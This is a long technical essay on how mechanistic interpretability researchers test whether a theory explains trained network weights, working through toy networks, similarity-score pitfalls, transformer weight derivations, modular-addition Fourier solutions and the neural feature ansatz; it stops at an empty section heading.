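# Standards of evidence for claiming that a theoretical model explains trained network weights

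## What it means for a theory to explain trained weights

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, using many numbers called weights. Engineers write the program, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, and training doesn't show what any particular weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, try to explain the weights by proposing theories, which can be a formula, an idealised algorithm, or a causal diagram of the network's internal steps. They test these theories in several ways, and a theory can pass one test and fail another because "explains" means something different in each.

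### How a network computes and learns

The weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The network takes an input as a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next matrix. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last step produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

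Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model this is normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where the gradient is how fast the loss rises with each weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure does not specify what algorithm the network will end up with.

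The standard architecture for large language models is the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Its distinctive part is attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, using three separate weight matrices. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions.

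Any test of a theory also depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs the network is run on and how often each kind occurs. Suppose a network receives two numbers and returns the second. If every test input contains the same number twice, the theory "it returns the first" passes without an error. Training data can similarly leave some weights undetermined. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that perfectly solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. In the first layer, the weights that act on input directions absent from the training data can take any value. A theory of the task alone therefore can't predict those weights, though a theory of the starting values and the training procedure might.

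### Three kinds of theory

Some theories derive a formula for the weights from the training process. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this for a transformer made only of attention layers, by expanding the gradients and keeping the largest term. They show that after s steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, from a very small random start, the output matrix, which produces the logits, is W ≈ sηB. B is a table of word-pair statistics. Its entry for tokens i and j is how often "i then j" occurs in the text, minus the share j would have if every token followed i equally often. They prove that the error is at most 3s²η². Because this bound grows as s² while the predicted term grows only as s, the theorem is informative only early in training, and whether the formula still fits later has to be measured.

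An idealised algorithm need not mention training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the well-known example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network learned a Fourier strategy that represents numbers as angles and adds them by combining rotations, whereas a person would add and carry.

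A causal diagram is looser, because it lists internal steps and the arrows between them but may leave the arithmetic open. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some components detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final one checks for four right angles. They split such an explanation into a *what*, the algorithm, and a *where*, the part of the network that carries out each step. The *where* is needed to check the diagram against the network's internals.

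### Three claims that "explains" can carry

Someone who says that a theory explains a network's weights may mean that the weights look as the theory predicts. They may mean that the predicted structure does the work, so that the behaviour depends on it. Or they may mean that the theory foretells what the network will do. It is tempting to treat these as stronger and weaker versions of one claim, but they come apart completely, even in a network small enough to do by hand. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two intermediate activations, h₁ and h₂, and an output y:

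- h₁ = 10·x₁
- h₂ = 1·x₂
- y = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂

The network returns x₂. The entries of its first weight matrix are (10, 0, 0, 1). The 10 accounts for nearly all of the matrix's size but does not affect the output, because it feeds only into h₁, which the next layer multiplies by zero.

Under a "big-weight theory", the first matrix is (10, 0, 0, 0). Cosine similarity, a common measure of resemblance, treats two matrices as lists of numbers and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the theory's matrix and the real one is 0.995. Yet deleting the predicted weight from the real network changes no output, and replacing the real matrix with the theory's makes the output 0 for every input.

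A "halves theory" has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In this theory, each intermediate activation carries half of x₂ (h₁ = h₂ = 0.5·x₂), and the last layer adds the halves (y = h₁ + h₂). It correctly predicts the output for every possible input. But its first matrix, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the real one, and its causal account is false, because setting h₁ to zero should halve the output but leaves it unchanged.

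The final theory, a "route theory", is a causal diagram in which only the route x₂ → h₂ → y matters. Cutting that route makes the output always zero, and cutting everything else leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the predicted structure does produce the behaviour. But the diagram omits sign and strength, so it doesn't determine whether an input of x₂ = 4 yields 4, −4 or 400. It also resembles the first matrix poorly, since a matrix whose only nonzero weight is the one the diagram allows has a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the real one.

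This example is contrived to make the zero in the last line easy to see. In a large network, many later components use the same activations, so nobody can tell at a glance which of the large weights matter, and the three claims need separate evidence.

Researchers differ on which claim they want to establish. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, whether or not it describes the model's mechanisms, and the halves theory meets that standard perfectly.

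### Same outputs or same steps

Most interpretability researchers use "faithful" in a stricter sense, usually starting from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on that paper to say that an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being faithful to how the model reasons, and that faithfulness comes in degrees. The 2026 paper also cites a crude but useful check from Adebayo and colleagues: if an explanation method gives the same output after someone scrambles the model's weights, it explains nothing about the model.

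Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, further divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. Given x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the toy network has activations (30, 4) and outputs 4. The halves theory gives activations (2, 2) and also outputs 4, so it is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

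The two-layer networks studied by Braun and colleagues can compute the same function with very different weights. Their output is W₂W₁x, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output unchanged because the two Qs cancel. Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solve a task linking items to their positions in a hierarchy, while the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

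Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent. Because the picture shows the output for every pixel, the networks agree across the entire input space. Internally, however, the evolved network builds the skull from fairly clean, reusable parts, while the one trained by gradient descent splits single concepts into redundant pieces and mixes them with unrelated ones.

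Even if a theory's outputs match the network's everywhere, the steps matter, mainly because networks change. Suppose further training raises the zero in the toy network's last layer to 0.1, so that the output becomes x₁ + x₂. Nothing in the halves theory indicated that this was possible, but anyone who knew the real steps could see that a small change to one weight would add x₁ to the output. Kumar and colleagues found something similar when they varied individual weights, with the evolved networks far better at varying the underlying concepts of their pictures. Outside toy cases, we also only know that the outputs agree on the inputs somebody tried.

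The phrase "closely match" is a weakness in the definition of explanatory faithfulness, though. On the same input, the big-weight theory predicts hidden activations of (30, 0) where the real ones are (30, 4). The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the small part the theory misses determines the entire output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognize the general difficulty. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they extend it to the choice of metric.

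### Is the explanation already in the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make a bolder claim, that an explanation of a model's behaviour is already present inside the model and the researcher's job is to extract it. They call this the ur-explanation, the idealised explanation of the behaviour on some input distribution in terms of the model's learned internal structures. They argue that training data inherit regularities from the world, so a network that does well on unfamiliar inputs must have captured some of those regularities in its internal structure, and that this structure is the reason for its answers. The ur-explanation may be uninteresting, since a model can memorise or rely on faulty rules of thumb, but it still exists, and a researcher's explanation can fail to match it.

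Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument to explain how researchers could tell that they are close to the ur-explanation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument to defend realism about science, saying that if our theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new results would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply it to the network, taking its success on new data as a reason to think that its activations stand for real features of the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses the information in those activations, they argue that it probably approximates the ur-explanation, since otherwise the agreement would be a fluke. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

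Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, the complete trace of the arithmetic it performs on an input. The trace is in the network and matches every layer exactly, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the arithmetic, and they insist that what to leave out depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. A sceptic can therefore argue that a person creates a useful explanation rather than finding it in the network.

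The sceptic can also object to comparing a theory with a network layer by layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept the distinction between the two kinds of faithfulness but point out that depth is an implementation choice, because one can flatten a computation that spans many layers or spread a short one over several. Kumar and colleagues, for example, took their evolved networks, whose connections skipped freely across layers, and rebuilt them as ordinary stacks of layers that perform the identical computation, with extra connections that only carry numbers forward. A layer-by-layer comparison would treat the two versions differently. Gauderis and colleagues prefer to compare explanation and model component by component, which helps, but someone still has to choose the components.

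Whether an algorithm counts as being "in the network" also depends on how its steps may be located. Locating a step requires a mapping from the network's activations to the values of that step. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network maps onto any algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a sensible reason for this restriction, which is that later parts of the system can probably make easy use of information that a linear function can recover. But this is a rule of thumb, and the same paper cites exceptions in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

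The elephant and skull examples show that success at a task does not reveal which steps produced it, so the no-miracles argument cannot infer any particular mechanism from good performance. This is a weaker objection to Ayonrinde and Jaburi than it seems, because they can reply that two networks with different insides simply have two ur-explanations. A stronger objection would need one fixed network with several incompatible explanations that all pass, which Méloux and colleagues report for very small networks. Some evidence also favours Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Braun and colleagues prove that when the weights must be as small as the task permits, the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer. They also find that networks robust to noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task. Training that favours small weights or robustness to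 noise would therefore leave much less room for representations like the elephant.

The sceptic has the stronger argument about uniqueness, but the distinction between same outputs and same steps does not depend on uniqueness. Once someone has chosen the components to compare, the inputs and the measure of closeness, it is a matter of fact whether an explanation's steps match the network's. The halves theory fails when the components are individual activations. The network does not determine these choices. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which they should depend on the explanation's purpose, such as prediction or control. Anyone who uses an explanation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, would have to defend the choices openly.

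## Comparing predicted weights with learned weights

If a theory gives a formula for the weights, the most direct test is to compute the predicted matrix and compare it with the learned one. A close match shows that the weights look as predicted, but not that the network relies on the predicted part.

### Turning a score into a residual

The tester first derives a matrix T from the theory, ideally without consulting the trained network at all. They then take the learned matrix W from a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, and compute the cosine similarity:

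c = ⟨W, T⟩ / (‖W‖ · ‖T‖)

Here ⟨W, T⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and T, and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The tester repeats the measurement at later checkpoints because a formula that fits early in training may stop fitting.

These scores are easy to overrate. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so we can give the theory the benefit of the doubt and use whichever multiple of T fits W best. Subtracting that multiple from W leaves a residual R at right angles to T, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives its size:

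‖R‖ / ‖W‖ = √(1 − c²)

A score of 0.9995 leaves a residual with about 3% of the norm of the learned weights. A score of 0.9 leaves 44%, and 0.7 leaves 71%, which is slightly more than the part the theory accounts for. Using squared norms is also correct and makes the fit look better, since a score of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the squared norm. But a layer's output scales with its weights, not with their squares, so the unsquared figure is a better guide to how much the unexplained part could affect the output.

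### Deriving the weights of a small transformer

Im and colleagues derived several formulas, including W ≈ sηB for a transformer's output matrix after s training steps at learning rate η. Their attention-only network has a single attention matrix in each layer in place of the query and key matrices. Every matrix has one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary, so each entry corresponds to a pair of words. This design makes it possible to compare predicted and learned weights directly. Most transformers use shorter internal vectors whose coordinates have no obvious meaning.

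The derivation follows the first few steps of training. If all the weights start at zero, the network gives every word the same probability. The error signal can reach the other matrices only through the output matrix, which is still zero, so the first step changes only the output matrix and sets it to ηB. The signal reaches the value matrices on the second step and the attention matrices on the third.

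After k steps the output matrix is about kηB, so the next step adds about kη²ΦᵀBᵀ to each value matrix, where Φ is another table of text statistics. Over s steps, these additions sum to ½s(s − 1)η²ΦᵀBᵀ. Each update to the attention matrices depends on both the output and value matrices, so the attention matrices grow faster, roughly as ⅛s⁴η⁴Q, where Q is a fourth table. Im and colleagues call these the leading terms, and their theorem bounds the size of the remaining terms.

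All the tables come from counting words in the training text:

- The bigram matrix B is the earlier table of how often one word directly follows another.
- The interchangeability matrix is BᵀB. Its entry for two words is high if both are common and tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, "happy" scores highly with "sad", "excited" and "scared".
- The context matrix Φ records how often one word appears anywhere before another, averaged over positions and then centred. It links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "water".
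- The attention prediction Q combines them. For each text, Im and colleagues multiply the interchangeability matrix by the context matrix and use the product to score how well each earlier word fits each next word. They centre the scores, reassign each one from the next word to the word just before it (the one that does the attending), and average over texts. An entry of Q is high when attending to one word helps to predict what follows the other.

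Im and colleagues chose the word examples from lists of the 30 highest-scoring words, so the examples illustrate the matrices but don't test them. The main strength of the approach is that the theory has no adjustable parts. Im and colleagues don't fit B, Φ or Q to the trained network, so a match can't come from tuning the theory.

### The proved window and the measured run

For a text length T and L layers, the theorem limits the error to 3s²η² for the output matrix, 12s³η³ for each value matrix and 13s⁵η⁵T for each attention matrix. These limits hold only while

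s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L)).

Im and colleagues tested the theory on a 3-layer network with T = 200 and a vocabulary of 3,000 words, which makes the two quantities in the brackets 0.044 and 0.028. At a learning rate of 0.005, the smaller quantity limits the guarantee to 5.6 steps, so it covers the first five. At the higher rate they also tried, 0.05, the limit is 0.56 of a step, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the first step.

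The measured run lasted 3,200 steps, 640 times the guaranteed window. It trained on 65,536 stories in batches of 2,048, which makes 32 steps per epoch (one pass through the data), for 100 epochs. The theorem also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, but the experiment used one batch per step and computed the predicted matrices from the first batch alone.

Even inside the window, the theorem limits only the absolute error and does not directly limit cosine similarity. At step five and a rate of 0.005, the predicted output matrix has norm 0.025‖B‖, and the permitted error is 0.0019. The theorem therefore guarantees some resemblance between the predicted and learned matrices only if ‖B‖ exceeds 0.075, which is doubtful for a table of frequencies spread over nine million cells. For the attention matrices, the permitted error is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the predicted term is about 2.2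 × 10⁻⁸ times ‖Q‖. Q would need a norm above 1,000 for the theorem to guarantee any resemblance, but Q is an average of centred scores, so its norm is far smaller. The theorem explains where the formulas come from, but showing that they describe the learned weights requires measurement.

That evidence is strong at the lower learning rate. The table gives the lowest cosine similarity at any checkpoint, first for the 100-epoch run and then for a 10-epoch run in which Im and colleagues split the text into 10,000 word pieces.

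| Matrix | Whole words: lowest cosine | Residual | Word pieces: lowest cosine | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9995 | 3.2% | 0.9999 | 1.3% |
| Value | 0.9992 | 4.1% | 0.9988 | 4.9% |
| Output | 0.9985 | 5.5% | 0.9979 | 6.5% |

At the higher rate, the agreement weakened during training. Every matrix still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 epochs, so the residual could be as large as 44% of the norm. After 100 epochs every similarity was still above 0.7, so the residual could be as large as 71%.

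In these formulas, progress depends on the product sη, not on the number of epochs. The slow run ends at sη = 16, which the fast run reaches after 10 epochs. The near-perfect scores therefore cover only as much training as the fast run completes in roughly its first tenth.

The fast run ended with the loss at 5.35, down from 8.00. That corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 210 equally likely words, so this was still a poor language model. Im and colleagues conclude that the predicted features remain informative "well beyond" the early stage. That is fair if the early stage means the period the theorem covers, but by ordinary standards for language models, the whole experiment took place early in training.

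### A looser comparison with Pythia

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights and publicly available checkpoints. They couldn't compare matrices directly because the theory predicts none of the right shape for Pythia's weights. Those weights act on internal vectors instead of words, and each layer has several attention units (called heads) working in parallel, as well as an MLP, a block that processes every token separately.

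They worked around this by running each vocabulary token through the model by itself and recording the vectors entering and leaving every layer. For attention, they averaged the product of the key and query matrices over the heads and used the recorded vectors to convert the result into a table of token pairs. They then compared the covariance matrix of that table with the covariance matrix of Q, computed from 100,000 samples of web text. A covariance matrix measures how much the rows for any two tokens vary together, and it loses some of the information in the original matrix. For the value prediction, they compared the covariance of ΦᵀBᵀ with the covariance of the vectors leaving each layer, and did not use Pythia's value weights.

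Early in training, the predicted and learned weights agreed very strongly at every layer, except in the attention comparison for the first layer. The agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Among the individual heads examined in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 13 diverged from one another fastest. A second collection of web text gave very similar results, and leaving out the MLP's contribution made little difference except in the first layer.

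This is decent evidence that word statistics shape which tokens a real language model treats alike at the start of training. It is weaker evidence about weights, because it compares them only indirectly, through activations and covariances. The evidence is also stronger for early checkpoints than for the final one, which is the model people use.

### Does the network use the predicted part?

Im and colleagues then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the network trained at the higher rate, and measured the loss after each removal. This is a simple form of ablation, which means deleting part of a network to see what changes. The intact network had a loss of 5.349.

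| Matrix losing its predicted part | Loss |
|---|---|
| Attention, by layer | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, by layer | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Without the predicted part of its output matrix, the network did worse than uniform guessing among 3,000 words, which has a loss of 8.006. The network also clearly depends on the predicted parts of its value matrices. But it barely uses the predicted parts of its attention matrices. Removing the predicted part of an attention matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012, even though that part made up more than 0.7 of the matrix's norm.

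Im and colleagues say that the theory predicts this ordering because the output matrix receives the largest-order updates and the attention matrices the smallest. In the formulas, the output term grows with sη, the value term with (sη)² and the attention term with (sη)⁴. The ordering follows inside the theorem's window, where sη is far below one and higher powers are smaller. After 100 epochs at a rate of 0.05, however, sη is 160, so higher powers are larger. Any ranking then must depend on the sizes of B, Φ and Q and on how far the weights have departed from the formulas. The explanation may still be right, because the products of small frequencies that make up Q are tiny, but the powers of sη alone don't establish it.

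They did not report the converse test, which would keep only the predicted part of each matrix and delete the residual. Without it, we don't know whether the predicted parts alone are enough to produce a loss near 5.35 or whether much of the performance depends on the large residuals. The attention result is also ambiguous. Attention may contribute little at this stage, or its residual may be sufficient without the predicted part. Deleting whole attention matrices would have distinguished these possibilities.

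### A formula with free choices in it

A different kind of match comes from modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic mentioned earlier. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a two-layer network that adds n and m modulo p. In this solution, hidden neuron k receives

cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)

and squares it. The neuron's output then counts towards each possible answer q with weight cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). Each neuron has its own three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves sideways.

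Squaring the sum produces several waves, one of which depends only on n + m. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, multiplying that wave by the output weight gives a term proportional to cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). This cosine is 1 for every neuron when q is the right answer, so the contributions add up. For any other q, the terms with different frequencies cancel. The other waves keep random phases and also largely cancel if the network is wide enough.

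Gromov's formula can't be compared with a trained network entry by entry, because the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary and the formula leaves the phases random apart from the one condition. Even a good match could have a cosine similarity near zero. Gromov instead checked trained networks for the properties that the formula requires. In these networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered sharply around zero. Gromov also split each neuron's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio, which is high if one frequency dominates and low if the weight is spread across many. The trained network's ratio rose during training but levelled off below the formula's. Gromov attributed the gap to "quite a bit of noise" that more data and longer training reduce.

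Part of what the formula misses makes the trained network better, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole residual as noise. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, which Gromov attributes to training's ability to tune individual phases that the formula draws at random. In an example with p = 97, the formula's output contained faint false signals, from waves that depend on 2n, 2m or n − m, that were absent from a trained network's output.

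Later comparisons with Gromov's solution vary in how much they measure. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many numbers and, using logarithms, to multiplication. It describes trained weights as "qualitatively similar" to the formula on the basis of their inverse participation ratios. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a "near-perfect match" for a model trained on arithmetic with variables, but it compares pictures of the inputs to a single neuron.

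He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more precise account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network of 512 neurons with p = 23 and found that a single frequency dominated each neuron. Cosine curves fit the learned weights almost exactly. Because both inputs share first-layer weights in this network, Gromov's condition requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, and the neurons followed this rule closely.

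Still, the frequency, phase and height of each curve came from the trained weights. The fit shows that a short description suffices for each neuron, which is a discovery because the 23 input weights and 23 output weights could have taken any values. It does not show that anyone could have predicted those numbers in advance, whereas Im and colleagues did make such a prediction for their transformer.

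### Why training reaches Fourier weights

To supply the missing prediction, several papers from 2026 try to explain why training produces such weights. He and colleagues attribute them to competition between frequencies inside each neuron. Random starting weights contain every frequency at some strength. When these weights are small, the frequencies grow almost independently, and each grows faster the larger it starts and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. A small early lead soon grows until one frequency dominates. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting values determine which frequency wins.

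They proved the result for neurons that square their input, but the network they trained used the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero. To connect the two cases, they replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed perfect with squaring or absolute value but fell to 4.1%, about chance, when they let the input through unchanged. This suggests that the trained network relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

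Their account also covers grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. When a quarter of the addition table was held back from training, several frequencies at first grew within each neuron and the network memorised its examples. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, then removed the weaker frequencies. Incomplete removal may explain some of the noise that Gromov saw.

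Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes the Fourier description because it starts by splitting the weights into frequencies. They start instead from the training data, using tables that give, for each first number, the probability of every pair of second number and answer. For modular addition, these tables shift the numbers around the clock face, and the Fourier waves are the patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged except for a multiplying factor. The same method predicts a different set of patterns, the Hadamard basis, for XOR, which compares numbers bit by bit. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found neurons that each concentrated on a single pattern from that basis.

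Predicting a new structure before looking is better evidence than fitting a known one, but the numerical support from Wang and colleagues is modest. Their approximate gradients reached a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real ones, which by the earlier conversion leaves a residual of 44%. They also ran a simplified model and a real network of 50 neurons from the same starting weights, with p = 7, which allows only three frequencies. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified model correctly predicted it for 93% of those, compared with about a third expected by chance. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

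Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that training need not select a single frequency. The proof concerns one ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. From some starting weights, which random initialisation produces with positive probability, the neuron switches off permanently after a finite time, and its weights freeze with their variation spread over more than one frequency. An appendix that Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table.

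The counterexample rules out the claim that training on modular addition always drives a neuron to one frequency. Any formula for the final weights therefore needs conditions on the starting point and the training method, and a tester should check that the network in question meets them. The counterexample doesn't contradict He and colleagues' findings for wide networks, because a single neuron can't solve modular addition.

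The timing of the comparison also matters. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and followed them from step 4,500 to step 12,000, a window fixed in advance. During this window, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks continued to answer every training example correctly. But accuracy on unseen examples rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum of the two inputs rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

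That share should be compared with 0.4 rather than 1. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that even an ideal network with squaring neurons reaches only 0.4, because squaring also produces the waves in 2n, 2m and n − m that Gromov's phases have to cancel. Their result means that a flat training loss doesn't show that the weights have settled, and a comparison made at the start of the plateau could give a very different answer from one made at the end.

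## How similarity scores can mislead

The toy network introduced earlier takes x₁ and x₂ and returns x₂. The big-weight theory had a high cosine similarity but the wrong outputs, while the halves theory had a low cosine similarity but the right outputs. The network is small enough to show why this happens.

### One small matrix, five theories

Suppose a linear network has the first weight matrix diag(10, 1), which has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its last layer multiplies the two hidden activations by 0 and 1 and adds the results, so the network returns its second input, x₂. A theory predicts that the first matrix is diag(10, −1). The products of matching entries sum to 100 − 1 = 99, and each matrix has a norm of √101, so the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. But a network with the predicted matrix would return −x₂ instead of x₂.

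Some theories predict the Gram matrix WᵀW instead of the weight matrix W. The Gram matrix records how strongly a layer responds to each input and how much those responses overlap. It is diag(100, 1) for both W = diag(10, 1) and W = diag(10, −1), so a theory that predicts one of these when the trained weights are the other gets a perfect score if only Gram matrices are compared.

The table sets this theory beside the big-weight theory, diag(10, 0), and three new ones.

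| Predicted first matrix | Predicted last layer | Cosine | Cosine of Gram matrices | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, −1) | (0, 1) | 0.98 | 1 | −x₂ |
| diag(10, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.995 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| diag(1000, 100) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100x₂ |
| diag(10, 1) with its rows swapped | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | x₂ |
| diag(10, 10) | (0, 0.1) | 0.77 | 0.71 | x₂ |

The theories with the wrong output score well mainly because large weights dominate the score. The weight of 10 supplies 100 of the 101 units in the squared norm, so a theory that gets it right can get the weight of 1 wrong and still score well. With Gram matrices, the larger weight's share rises to 10,000 out of 10,001. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a theory whose outputs are a hundred times too large still gets a perfect score of 1.

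Gram matrices discard orientation as well. If Q is any rotation or reflection, then (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Flipping the sign of one activation is a reflection, so no comparison of Gram matrices can detect it. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, always has the identity as its Gram matrix. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) shows that several popular similarity indices give every pair of orthogonal matrices the same score, however different the two matrices are.

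The theories with the right output score badly because networks have symmetries. For example, the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary, which also ruled out an entry-by-entry test of Gromov's formula. Swapping two neurons together with their output weights leaves the function unchanged, but the old and new matrices may have no nonzero entries in the same positions. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. Braun and colleagues list further changes that preserve the function, such as duplicating a neuron and halving both copies' outgoing weights, or adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

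Min and Wang's own index, also called DOCS, matches each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other matrix and summarises the best matches, so swapping or rescaling neurons does not lower the score. But because the index uses the absolute value of each cosine, it would still give diag(10, −1) a perfect score.

Zero is also the wrong reference point for Gram matrices. Two large, unrelated random matrices have a cosine similarity near 0 because positive and negative products cancel, but the diagonal entries of their Gram matrices are sums of squares, so the products of those entries can't cancel. If the original matrices have k rows and d columns of independent, normally distributed numbers, the similarity of their Gram matrices is about k/(k + d), which is one half for square matrices.

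### The neural feature ansatz

A leading theory of what networks learn is a claim about Gram matrices. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, called it the deep neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. It states that in every layer of a trained network

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

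where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input on training example i. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one of the layer's inputs. So the ansatz says that a layer gives the most weight to whatever most affects the network's answer.

The original evidence looked strong. On four tasks with photographs of celebrities' faces, the correlation between the trained Gram matrix and the AGOP in the first layer ranged from 0.970 for detecting neckties to 0.998 for detecting smiles. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also included a sensible baseline, the correlation between the trained Gram matrix and the one at the start of training, and the correlation with the AGOP was consistently higher.

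They used the AGOP to discover that a network trained to detect lipstick relied on people's eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips cut accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes cut it by 27.22 points. This is causal evidence about what the network uses, and it supports the AGOP as a map of sensitivity. It doesn't test whether the AGOP resembles WᵀW, and would be just as strong if the two looked nothing alike.

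Simple proportionality soon proved too simple, and later versions of the ansatz raise the AGOP to a power. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L matrices in turn with no nonlinear step, show why. The gradient of such a network is the same for every input, so with two layers the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Suppose the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting gives

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

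The AGOP is a power of the first layer's Gram matrix, and each extra layer raises that power by one. In a network with L layers, the Gram matrix therefore equals the AGOP to the power 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this relation holds throughout training if the layers start out balanced and training proceeds in infinitesimally small steps. With weight decay, networks whose layers start out unbalanced approach the relation exponentially fast.

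The right exponent is therefore 1/2 for two linear layers and 1/5 for five, but this proof does not determine it for a nonlinear network. A tester can try several exponents and keep the one that fits best, which makes the exponent an adjustable parameter. Cosine similarity may not show which exponent is right when one direction dominates the matrix. For example, diag(100, 1) has a similarity of 0.99995 with its own square.

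### A false ansatz with a high score

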